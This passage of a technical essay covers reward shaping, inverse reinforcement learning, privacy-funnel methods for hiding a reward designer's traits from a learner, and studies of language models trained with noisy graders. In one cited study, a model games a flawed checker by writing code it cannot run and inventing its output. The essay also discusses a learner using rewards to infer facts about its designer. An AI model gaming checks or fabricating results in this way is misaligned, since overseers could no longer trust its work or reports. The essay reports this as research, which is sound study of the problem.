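Ana's and Ben's standardised rewards no longer differ, so a learner that thought the two equally likely to be its designer learns nothing from them about which one it is. It would have learned 1 bit from the original first reward. Advancing is still the best policy, by the same margin of 0.2. The method works because adding potentials to a reward lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential, so the changes to reward and value cancel.

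Scaling needs one more step. A designer who pays ten times what Ana pays ends up with −20% of 10, or −2, for quitting, where Ana has −0.2. Dividing each standardised reward by its largest entry, ignoring signs, turns both into −1. (If every entry is 0, all policies are equally good and there is nothing to divide.)

Every designer has to use the same $\pi$. If Ben had chosen a policy that tosses a coin at the start, he would have sent 0.1 for advancing and −0.1 for quitting, and the learner could again have distinguished him from Ana. The shared policy doesn't have to be good. The coin-tossing policy works as well as any other if both designers use it, and they can estimate its values by running it many times.

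The coarser sets, which preserve only the best policies, have a simpler standard member. It gives 0 for every best action and −1 for every other action. This reward contains only task content, but a designer must already know the best actions to write it, and designers who know them are often the ones who least need reinforcement learning. The circuit designer knows which layout she wants, so she can send this reward immediately. Someone training a program to design a transit network can't, because the training is meant to find the best actions.

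An easier way to remove some shaping is to give the learner only the total reward for each completed run, which is 0.9 for advancing under either designer. Skalse and colleagues prove that these totals can't reveal shaping whose potential is 0 at every starting state, whereas rewards for parts of a run do reveal it. However, the learner then gets no guidance during the run.

### When incidental differences matter

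The theorems concern the best policy, but a learner has to find that policy first. Many learners keep an estimate of how good each action is. After each step, they revise the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose all estimates begin at 0 and each revision replaces the old estimate completely. On its first trip through Ana's chain, the learner receives 0 for the first step and its estimates for the middle state are still 0, so its estimate for advancing from the start stays at 0. It becomes 0.9 only on the second trip. Under Ben's reward, it is 0.9 after the first step of the first trip. In a chain of ten steps with a reward only at the end, the same learner would need ten trips before that reward affected its first decision.

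For several common algorithms, shaping has exactly the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates. The potentials are hints about which states are promising, and they speed up training if they are good and slow it down if they are bad. Either way, they can reveal what the designer believed about the task. Removing them to hide those beliefs may lengthen training, even though the final policy is no worse. The standardised chain is easy to learn because it immediately penalises quitting, but that depends on having used the best policy as $\pi$.

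Ana's and Ben's rewards can favor different actions again if the discount changes, because Ben's potentials are guaranteed to preserve the best action only at the discount he wrote them for. If the learner discounts at 0.5 instead of 0.9, advancing returns 0.5 under Ana's reward and 0.9 under Ben's. Quitting returns 0.7 under both, so the program should quit for Ana and advance for Ben.

Redistribution has the same weakness when the environment changes. Suppose that waiting for someone to bring a can gives the robot a reward of 1.2 on its last outing. Searching averages 1 under both designers' rewards, so the robot should wait under either. On a carpeted floor, the battery runs low half the time. Searching still averages 1 under the reward that ignores the battery, but it averages $0.5\times 0.75 + 0.5\times 2 = 1.375$ under the other, so a robot with that reward should search.

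Skalse and Abate prove that no change in dynamics, however small, is safe in general. After any change, each set of formerly equivalent rewards contains some that are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. Reaching this worst case can take extreme rewards. If the chance of a low battery rises only from 0.20 to 0.21, a redistribution that lifts the average reward for searching from 1 to 1.2 needs rewards 20 apart, such as −3 for a high battery and 17 for a low one. Designers who use rewards of ordinary size run less risk from a small change, but still some. The averaging step ties a standardised reward to one environment. A designer who expects to move the program elsewhere could skip that step and accept that any redistribution in her reward will remain visible.

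Scale can matter too, even in an unchanged environment. A standard model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, has the agent take every action with some probability and favour the better ones:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and a higher $\beta$ makes mistakes rarer. With $\beta = 1$, an agent facing Ana's returns of 0.9 and 0.7 advances about 55% of the time. Multiplying all her rewards by ten raises this to about 88%. An optimal policy would advance in both cases, so an observer couldn't use it to infer the scale of the rewards. Someone observing the Boltzmann policy can infer the scale if they know $\beta$, but otherwise they can't distinguish large rewards from a high $\beta$.

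Skalse and Abate show that this applies beyond one formula. Suppose a policy responds smoothly to the reward, so that tiny changes in the reward never make it jump, and ignores the reward's scale. If any reward is scaled down towards zero, the policy stays the same along the way and can't jump at the end, so it must equal the policy for a reward of zero. The policy is therefore the same for every reward and has learned nothing. A smoothly responding policy that learns anything must be sensitive to scale for at least some rewards.

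With some training methods, the scale of a reward is part of what the task needs. Methods that add a bonus for randomness train the learner to maximise reward and unpredictability together, so the size of the rewards determines how much randomness is worthwhile. Skalse and Abate prove that the resulting policies determine the reward, including its scale, up to shaping and redistribution. This fits the result by Chirra and colleagues that acting as randomly as possible fails to hide a reward's ordering of policies. A designer who uses such a method can't standardise the scale without also adjusting the bonus.

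Human comparisons can also reveal the sizes of reward differences. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, raters' choices between two runs reveal more about the reward if the raters make more mistakes when the runs are close than if they choose perfectly. Perfect choices show only which run is better, but if raters pick the better run 55% of the time, we also learn that the gap is small.

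Ties between options can also reveal incidental content in the reward. If the reward for quitting is raised to 0.9, both options at the start are equally good. Suppose the learner described above tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher estimate, advancing if the estimates are equal. Under Ana's reward, it estimates 0 for advancing and 0.9 for quitting, so it quits from then on. Under Ben's, both estimates are 0.9, so it advances. Both policies are optimal, but anyone who knows how the learner works can tell from its behaviour which designer trained it.

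Skalse and Abate set this complication aside by assuming that the exact probabilities with which an optimal policy breaks ties carry no information. They also show that if a policy never takes some action, an observer can't tell whether that action was worse or tied for best. The observer can infer the full set of optimal policies only from a policy that takes every optimal action.

### Why one ranking fits many purposes

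Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but because of the same equivalences, many rewards fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

Their condition is easiest to see when the reward depends only on the current state. All actions in that state then earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that results. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

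$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

A reward makes the observed policy optimal when the policy's action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Values are weighted sums of rewards, so if two rewards meet this condition, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by adding criteria, such as preferring a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. The observed behaviour gives no reason to think the reward chosen this way is the true one.

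All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to guess both. Any reward then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward.

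One might hope that absurd explanations would lose out to simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and they find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. For a program that advances along the chain, these include:

- a planner that always advances, with a reward of zero;
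- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for advancing and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

Reversing both the planner and the reward always leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants an outcome from someone who wants the opposite and is reliably wrong about how to get it. This result depends on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could encode the true explanation as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. This is a conjecture supported by examples from psychology, and the case against relying on simplicity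 is strong without it.

A learner in training receives the reward directly, but it faces the same problem if it tries to infer the designer's purpose from that reward. Designers vary in how skilfully they turn a purpose into a reward. The reward that favours layout 5 could come from a competent maker of hearing aids or tracking tags, or from somebody who wanted a different chip and made a mistake. Unless the learner assumes something about how designers write rewards, it can't rule out any purpose.

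Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. A language model may have absorbed many of them from human writing.

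Such outside knowledge can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 30% of hearing-aid makers and 90% of tracking-tag makers want layout 5. If a learner initially assigns the two purposes equal probability, evidence that its designer wants layout 5 raises the probability of tracking tags to 75%. If the learner instead starts with a 90% probability of hearing aids, because nine out of ten orders at this firm are for them, the same evidence lowers that probability only to 75%.

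More tasks also narrow the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann use Amin and Singh's distinction between ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of a reward, and ambiguity that disappears when an observer sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Ambiguity that comes from an unknown planner need not disappear, however many environments the observer sees. Ambiguity about the circuit designer's ranking does disappear. On the first chip she reveals only that she wants layout 5. If a later chip has no room for layout 5, she has to reveal her favourite among the other seven, and if the favourites drop out one at a time, seven chips reveal all 15.3 bits of the ranking. The first chip didn't require her second choice, but a chip without room for layout 5 does, and makers of hearing aids and makers of tracking tags may disagree on that choice.

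## When a designer's traits can be removed without removing the task

Standardising a reward removes everything in it that doesn't affect the best policy, but the best policy can still be evidence about the designer. For example, if makers of tracking tags want layout 5 more often than makers of hearing aids do, then wanting layout 5 is evidence that a designer makes tracking tags rather than hearing aids. How much of that evidence she can remove depends on how closely the trait correlates with the task.

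People who share data with a service face the same problem. In *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who sends a company her film ratings to get recommendations but doesn't want it to work out her politics from them.

### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, turned this problem into an optimisation. Call the private trait $S$ (her politics) and the data $X$ (her ratings). The user sends a distorted version, $Y$, which she produces from $X$ by a rule that may involve chance. For a reward, $S$ is some fact about the designer, $X$ is the reward function she would write if she had nothing to hide, and $Y$ is the reward signal. (These letters follow the privacy literature, so $S$ no longer means the learner's record of rewards, and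 $X$ no longer means its outside knowledge.)

The privacy funnel is the problem

$$\min_{P(Y\mid X)\,:\; I(X;Y)\,\ge\, R} I(S;Y).$$

It selects the rule that leaks the least information about her politics while still giving the company at least $R$ bits about the ratings.

Encryption doesn't help here because it hides a message from everyone except the intended recipient, and in this problem the private information must be hidden from that recipient. The company needs $Y$ to make recommendations but can also use it to guess at politics, just as a learner needs the reward to find a good policy but can also use it to draw conclusions about the designer. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, distinguish privacy from secrecy on these grounds. A designer can encrypt her reward on its way to the learner, but once the learner decrypts it, only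 the traits she removed beforehand stay hidden.

Makhdoumi and colleagues also prove that a limit on mutual information limits more concrete threats. If the company pays some bounded penalty for bad guesses about $S$, seeing $Y$ can reduce its average penalty by at most a constant times $\sqrt{I(S;Y)}$. For a trait with two equally likely values, their bound implies that a signal leaking 0.01 bits can't let anyone guess the trait correctly more than about 62% of the time. (The true limit is about 56%.)

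The funnel is hard to solve exactly because its constraint makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a rule that no small change improves. Their algorithm starts by releasing $X$ unchanged, then repeatedly merges two values of the signal, each time choosing the pair that cuts leakage most while keeping at least $R$ bits about $X$. They tested it on US census data from 1994, with age and income as the private trait and age, gender and education level as the data. They also ran a version that looks for the leakiest rule at each level of disclosure. The gap between the two results shows how much more a careless rule could leak, since two signals that reveal the same amount about the data can reveal quite different amounts about the trait.

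### Usefulness for the task

The original funnel counts any information about $X$ as useful. This is the wrong objective for a designer, because much of her reward is incidental to the task.

Suppose only layouts 2 and 5 fit the chip's package, and she is equally likely to want either. Suppose also that half of all designers round their scores to multiples of 5, whichever layout they want. Her reward reveals two bits, the layout and the rounding habit, and she wants to hide the habit. She could send only the layout. She could also send a 1 if she either rounds and wants layout 5 or doesn't round and wants layout 2, and a 0 otherwise. Each signal carries one bit about $X$ and nothing about the habit, so they score equally under the funnel. But with the second signal, the learner still has only an even chance of choosing the layout she wants.

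The remedy is to write $T$ for the task content, which for this designer is just the layout she wants, and to require information about that:

$$\min_{P(Y\mid X)\,:\; I(T;Y)\,\ge\, R} I(S;Y).$$

*Variational Leakage* (2021) sets up the funnel this way, with a separate variable for the information the service needs. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) also allows the downstream task to determine what counts as useful. Fano's inequality gives the $R$ required for a chosen error rate.

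### When a signal can leak nothing

Each reward that a designer might write implies certain odds on her trait. Asoodeh and colleagues prove that a signal can carry some information about $X$ and none about $S$ if and only if two different mixtures of rewards imply the same odds. They call this condition weak independence.

For example, suppose a designer is equally likely to want layout 2, 5 or 7. Of the designers who want layout 2, 10% make tracking tags, compared with 90% for layout 5 and 50% for layout 7. Layouts 2 and 5 together also average 50%, so the designer can announce whether she wants layout 7 without changing the learner's 50% estimate that she makes tracking tags. The announcement gives the learner, on average, 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the layout.

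A signal can reveal something about the reward without changing the odds on the trait whenever there are more possible rewards than possible values of the trait. If the trait has two values, three or more rewards are always enough, because one reward's odds on the trait must lie between those of two others or equal one of them, so some mixture of the others reproduces them. No such signal exists if there are only two possible rewards and they imply different odds, because any message that makes one reward more likely also shifts the odds on the trait.

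That makes the condition look easier to satisfy than it is. A reward function has far more possible values than the designer's product, which is either a hearing aid or a tracking tag, so some leak-free signal nearly always exists, but it may be useless for the task. Calmon and colleagues, who derive an equivalent condition differently, also show that the trade-off improves when one signal covers many independent cases. Suppose ten designers each want layout 2 or 5, and that knowing which product a designer makes lets you predict her layout 90% of the time. Together they announce only whether an odd number of them want layout 5. This gives one full bit about their layouts and leaks only about 0.008 bits about their products. But a learner that receives it still has an even chance of getting any one chip's layout wrong.

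A designer can ensure that the surviving information is about the task by applying the test to the wanted layouts instead of to whole rewards, as in the layout 7 example.

### One task bit and three traits

For any signal at all, the leakage has a floor:

$$I(S;Y) \ge I(T;Y) - H(T\mid S).$$

The last term, $H(T\mid S)$, is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the trait is known. The floor holds because a signal's information about $T$ can't exceed its information about $S$ and $T$ together. That joint information is the signal's information about $S$ plus whatever it adds about $T$ once $S$ is known, and the added part is at most $H(T\mid S)$.

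Take the designer who wants layout 2 or layout 5 with equal probability, so that the task is one bit. If she wants to hide her rounding habit, which is independent of the layout, $H(T\mid S)$ is 1 bit and the floor is zero. She can reach it by paying 1 for the layout she wants and 0 for the other. The learner gets the whole task and learns nothing about the habit. (In the rewards that train language models, style rarely separates from content this neatly.)

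Suppose every hearing-aid maker wants layout 2, every tag maker wants layout 5, and the designer wants to hide which product she makes. The trait $S$ determines the task $T$, so $H(T\mid S) = 0$ and each bit about the layout leaks a full bit about the product. If a signal hides the product completely, the learner can only guess the layout.

Hiding a trait that is a function of the task does less damage when the task is larger. Suppose hearing-aid makers want one of layouts 1 to 4, tag makers want one of layouts 5 to 8, and all eight are equally likely. Knowing the product then leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the layout. A designer can reveal those 2 bits without revealing the product by naming a pair, such as "1 or 5" or "2 or 6", but the program will still pick the wrong layout half the time. *Robust Privatization with Multiple Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff* (2020) proves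 that whenever the trait $S$ is a function of the data $X$, leakage about the trait can be zero until $H(X\mid S)$ bits are revealed, and then rises linearly.

Partial correlation is probably the most common case. Suppose there are again two layouts, and that 90% of hearing-aid makers want layout 2 and 90% of tag makers want layout 5, with equally many of each maker. Then $H(T\mid S)$ is about 0.47 bits, so a signal that reveals the full layout must leak at least 0.53 bits. The table compares that signal with three weaker ones. In each case, the designer decides once, before training, what to send for the whole run.

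| Signal | Task information, in bits | Leakage, in bits | Program picks the right layout | Learner can guess the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted layout | 1.00 | 0.53 | 100% | 90% |
| The wanted layout, swapped for the other 20% of the time | 0.28 | 0.17 | 80% | 74% |
| The wanted layout 32.6% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.33 | 0.17 | 66% | 63% |
| The wanted layout or nothing, depending on the product | 0.20 | 0 | 60% | 50% |

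Uniform noise that swaps the layouts at random 20% of the time removes 67% of the leakage but 72% of the task information. Sending the true layout some of the time and nothing otherwise reduces both by the same factor. Asoodeh and colleagues prove that, for a trait and task related like this, no signal made from the layout alone does better. Any such signal leaks at least 0.53 bits about the product for each bit it carries about the layout.

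Success rates lead to different conclusions than bits do. With no signal, both guesses would be right half the time. The full signal raises the success rate by 50 points for the choice of layout and 40 points for the guess about the product. Random swaps reduce these gains to 30 and 24 points, 60% of each. A program trained on the swapped signal is also right more often than one that usually gets no signal. The signal that is sometimes missing scores better in bits because the learner always knows whether it has reliable information. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, argue for replacing mutual information in the funnel with measures tied more directly to such outcomes, including the probability of a correct guess. These measures are probably more useful to a designer who needs one good chip.

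The rule in the last row of the table leaks nothing. The impossibility proof by Asoodeh and colleagues doesn't cover this rule, because it takes the designer's product into account as well as her layout. Designers with unusual wishes, such as a hearing-aid maker who wants layout 5, always reveal them. Typical designers reveal theirs one time in nine and otherwise send nothing. Among hearing-aid makers, 10% then send layout 5, 10% send layout 2 and 80% send nothing. The figures for tag makers are the same, so the signal contains no evidence about the product. The rule provides 0.2 bits about the task, which is the most any rule with zero leakage can provide. Unusual designers always get the chip they want, while most typical ones have only an even chance of getting theirs.

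### What the learner finds out elsewhere

The zero in that last row covers only what the signal leaks by itself. The signal can still complete a disclosure when the learner combines it with another fact. Suppose the designer sends nothing, and the learner later sees that the finished chip uses layout 5. Only typical designers send nothing, so the learner can be certain that she makes tracking tags.

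Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that every useful signal has this problem. They examined Dalenius's 1977 goal that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. In their example, a database lists women's average heights by nationality. An adversary who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. Someone who has heard only the remark learns relatively little. The adversary can do this even if Terry Gross isn't in the database.

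The proof constructs such a remark for any useful database. Somebody who knows the data knows what an honest user will learn from it, and can turn part of that into a string of random-looking bits. They then publish the secret, flipping its bits wherever the string has a 1. The message looks random on its own, but anyone with access to the database can reconstruct the string and undo the flips. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because error-correcting codes let two people with slightly different answers recover the same string.

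A version for the circuit designer needs only one bit. Her reward conveys the layout she wants and leaks nothing about whether she rounds. The learner then finds a note saying "she either rounds and wants layout 5, or doesn't round and wants layout 2." The note alone reveals neither fact, but the learner already knows the layout from the reward and can now tell whether she rounds.

No designer can guarantee that a useful reward won't help expose a trait when combined with whatever else the learner discovers. As Dwork and Naor put it, "the obstacle is usefulness itself." An honest user and an adversary receive the same answers, and the user has no decryption key that the adversary lacks. Likewise, a learner can use the same reward both to improve its policy and to investigate its designer.

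The theorem doesn't show that hiding is pointless. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and say explicitly that the result is no reason to stop studying disclosure. The proof gives no reason to think that a note about rounding and layout 5 is likely to turn up in a learner's training data. The proof also requires the useful answers to be hard to predict, with roughly three times as many unpredictable bits as the secret. When every designer would send the same rewards, as when rewarding a valid proof of a stated theorem, the rewards contain no unpredictable bits about the designer that could disguise a secret.

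Ordinary background knowledge is a more realistic danger. A language model may already contain information about which companies round their scores or which products need low power. The designer can calculate how much the reward adds if she knows what information the learner already has, but usually she doesn't know. Dwork and Naor responded to the problem of background knowledge by changing the guarantee. Under differential privacy, a disclosure may still happen, but one person's data will have made little difference to it.

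### Measuring leakage with only one world

All these calculations use known odds, such as the 90% of tag makers who want layout 5. For some traits, such odds hardly make sense, because nobody can rerun training in worlds where people have a different psychology. This measurement problem comes from the discussion under Christiano's 2021 post.

A tester could still train an adversary to answer questions about people from the model's internal states, but would have to limit the adversary's time or computing power so that it didn't learn the answers independently. A limited adversary may miss information that the model stores in an obscure form. If the adversary can't answer the questions, the model may lack information about people, or the adversary may be too weak to find it.

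Designers can avoid the difficulty for facts that they can randomise. *policy restrictions and secret keeping ai*, a LessWrong post, describes an AI whose actions carry no mutual information about a secret, where the mutual information is calculated over a chosen set of possible worlds. It suggests drawing the secret at random so that its odds are known. The circuit designer could randomise her rounding habit by tossing a coin before each of many training runs, but she couldn't do the same for human psychology.

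If a fact can't be randomised, someone has to choose the possible worlds, and a poor choice has odd consequences. In the post's example, the fact is a three-digit door code, and in every chosen world a burglar tries the codes from 0 to 500 and gives up if none works. The AI then has to behave as if it hadn't noticed a burglar in the house, because his presence is evidence about the code. Adding worlds in which he starts at 999 and works down to 501 solves the problem. According to the post, an AI could also obey the rule and still pass on a password by scrambling it with publicly visible coin tosses, as Dwork and Naor do. The post suggests a stricter rule to block this.

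*Variational Leakage* points to a way to avoid this question by limiting the total information in the signal. It considers an adversary interested in an attribute that the system's designer never thought of. By the data processing inequality, $I(S;Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for every trait $S$, so a cap on $I(X;Y)$ covers even traits that nobody has listed or can define precisely. Whatever the learner already knows, a single pass-or-fail reward can add at most 1 bit to its knowledge of anything, including human psychology. In the example of the note, the reward reveals one bit about rounding, which is all the information it contains.

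But the cap is crude. A thousand pass-or-fail rewards could carry up to 1,000 bits, which is more than enough to describe a designer's product, habits and employer. The cap also covers only what the rewards add to what the learner already knows.

Even for a trait that a designer can randomise, mutual information is hard to estimate from samples. Asoodeh and Calmon report that the variance of a popular family of neural-network estimators can grow exponentially with the true value, and that the estimates may violate the data processing inequality. It is simpler to count an adversary's correct guesses. With 1,000 trained policies, its success rate at identifying the rounding habit would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, although a better adversary might succeed more often. Asoodeh and Calmon also list local differential privacy among the alternatives, which limits how much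 the probability of any signal can differ between one possible reward and another. A designer can check that limit from her own noise rule, without knowing the odds of any trait or training an adversary.

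## What noise and coarsening remove

How much noise or coarsening hides depends on how many rewards the learner collects and on whether the errors repeat.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for layout 5 and 0 for the other seven, and flips rewards with probability 0.1. With fresh noise, she decides each flip independently. Layout 5 then earns a 1 in 90% of its trials and each of the others in 10%, so a learner that tries every layout a few dozen times will almost certainly notice the difference. By then it has nearly all 3 bits of information about which layout she wants. It can't average out the noise to find the right layout without also learning her preference, because the right layout is the one she prefers.

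With fixed noise, the designer randomizes each layout's reward once, before training. Layout 5 has a 10% chance of never being rewarded, and each of the others has a 10% chance of always being rewarded. Repeating a trial gives the same result, so averaging doesn't help. The learner's best strategy is to pick at random among the rewarded layouts, which finds the right one about 65% of the time, however long it trains. The signal leaks about 1.87 bits. Fixed noise therefore removes information for good, but it also leaves the designer with a permanently worse program.

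This protection weakens when one preference affects many rewards. Suppose there are 10,000 layouts and the designer dislikes crossed wires in any of them. A fixed error in one layout's reward helps to hide her opinion of that layout. But if the errors are independent, a learner can detect the dislike by comparing the average reward of the thousands of layouts with crossed wires to that of the thousands without. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers drew 300,000 comparison labels once and held them fixed, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. Performance still followed the predicted scaling trend, though a little less tightly. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

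Fixed errors can also give a learner evidence that one person wrote two rewards, if the designer reuses the same eight coin tosses on her next chip and the learner sees both rewards.

### How many rewards it takes to average out noise

Suppose a pass/fail reward would have been $r$, either 1 or 0, and the designer flips it with probability $p$. Its average becomes

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r) = p + (1-2p)\,r.$$

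The added $p$ is the same for every action and so doesn't matter. The factor $1-2p$ does matter, because it shrinks every difference between a good action and a bad one. Meanwhile the random scatter of the rewards stays about as large as before. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2p)^2},$$

which is 6.25 at $p=0.3$ and 25 at $p=0.4$.

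For example, suppose two layouts pass an unreliable test 55% and 45% of the time. A learner needs about 134 trials of each to pick the better one with 95% confidence. Flipping 30% of results moves the pass rates to 52% and 48%, and the learner then needs about 840 trials of each. Flipping 40% moves them to 51% and 49%, which raises the number to about 3,400. At 50%, no number of trials is enough. Above 50% the signal improves again, since a learner that knows the designer flips 90% of results can reverse every result, leaving only 10% wrong.

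Fresh noise can hide small penalties because the number of trials needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. A gap 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many trials. If choosing the wrong layout lowers the reward by 1 and a crossed wire lowers it by 0.01, a noisy and fairly short training run can teach the layout while the penalty for crossed wires remains undetectable. But the designer has to stop training before the penalty becomes detectable, and the learner can detect it sooner by pooling every layout that has a crossed wire.

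Real graders rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes and a false negative is a right answer that fails. With unequal rates, the factor $1-2p$ becomes

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate},$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what it does to GRPO, the training algorithm from the coin-flip experiments. Let $b$ be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In their simplest model, with only one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

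$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below, and at exactly zero the model only drifts.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes about $1/J$ times as many steps, or 2.5 times at $J = 0.4$, whereas the averaging argument gives $1/J^2$ times as many samples, or 6.25 times. Their equation tracks the average update and ignores random variation between batches. Their estimate therefore suits very large batches, where the learner makes the same progress more slowly. When batches are small, random variation can swamp the weaker signal, and $1/J^2$ is the better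 guide.

### Language models trained with unreliable graders

Several groups have deliberately corrupted language models' rewards to test how much noise training can tolerate, and they disagree about the answer. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems, reversing the rewards for every answer to a random subset of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72%, but training collapsed when half were reversed.

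Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and redrew the noise each time a problem came up. When they reversed whole groups of answers, average performance fell by at most 1 point at flip rates up to 20%, by about 2 points at 30%, and substantially from 40% on. They had only 90 validation problems, and their 95% interval at the 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't claim a safe threshold.

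Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion when the errors in the answer keys stay fixed throughout training. They started with the keys used for the "incorrect label" reward in *Spurious Rewards* and found that 16.4% of these supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed the right answers, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wrong ones did no better than rewarding the answer's format. The average drop in benchmark score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%, and they found no harmless error rate.

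Checker errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a checker that also passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and its arithmetic stayed mostly sound, but it stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code that it couldn't run and to invent the output. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts on the same task mostly just delayed learning.

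| Study | Error in the reward | Test | Loss compared with clean rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups reversed, 30% of the time | Python problems | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Each unit-test result flipped, 10% of the time | Python problems | 3.2 |
| Lv and colleagues | Whole groups reversed, for 40% of questions | MATH-500 | 3.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | $J = 0.3$, mostly false negatives | Python problems | 4.8 |
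| Rad and colleagues | $J = 0.3$, mostly false positives | Python problems | 6.2 |
| Zhu and Kang | Every answer key wrong | MATH-500 | 9.0 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Any answer containing "python" passes | Decimal sums | 85.0 |

The figures for Rad and colleagues and for the "python" checker come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, who think the studies disagree mostly because they used different kinds of error. This seems right. Random reversals are independent of what the model does, so they average out over many questions. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also spread over thousands of questions, but they all came from the model's own mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on clean ones because it was already inclined to give those answers. Correcting for random noise didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

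Human errors can be just as persistent. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset of questions that models must turn into database queries, and corrected 372. Five models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the original.

Two of the studies conflict about random noise. Lv and colleagues write that flipping each answer's reward separately hardly counts as noise and can only slow convergence, so they reversed whole groups instead. Plesner and colleagues found separate flips more harmful. At a 10% rate, Qwen3 8B finished at 88.3% with whole groups reversed and 86.3% with separate flips, compared with 88.4% without noise. They had only two runs for the separate flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the algebra gives a reason for it. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses GRPO's comparison. If a fraction $p$ of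 groups is reversed, the average update is therefore $1-2p$ times the clean one, and it points the same way as long as $p$ is below one half. Separate flips scramble the order of the answers within the group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then distorts the result further.

The evidence is weaker for the prediction that noise affects only the rate of learning. Rad and colleagues' noisy runs ended with worse results than the clean one, and false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. The limited number of training steps may explain some of the loss. Another cause is the penalty that many training runs impose for straying from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the original model, and more steps won't help. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives these worse end points and reports that correcting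 for the noise recovers up to 6.7 points in maths.

A learner who knows the error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by $J$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a pass becomes $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$ and a fail becomes $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$, and the averages for right and wrong answers return to 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that training with this correction at these rates performed close to training on noise-free rewards across six benchmarks. So the designer gains little lasting protection from keeping her noise rate secret, and doing so may reduce the policy's performance.

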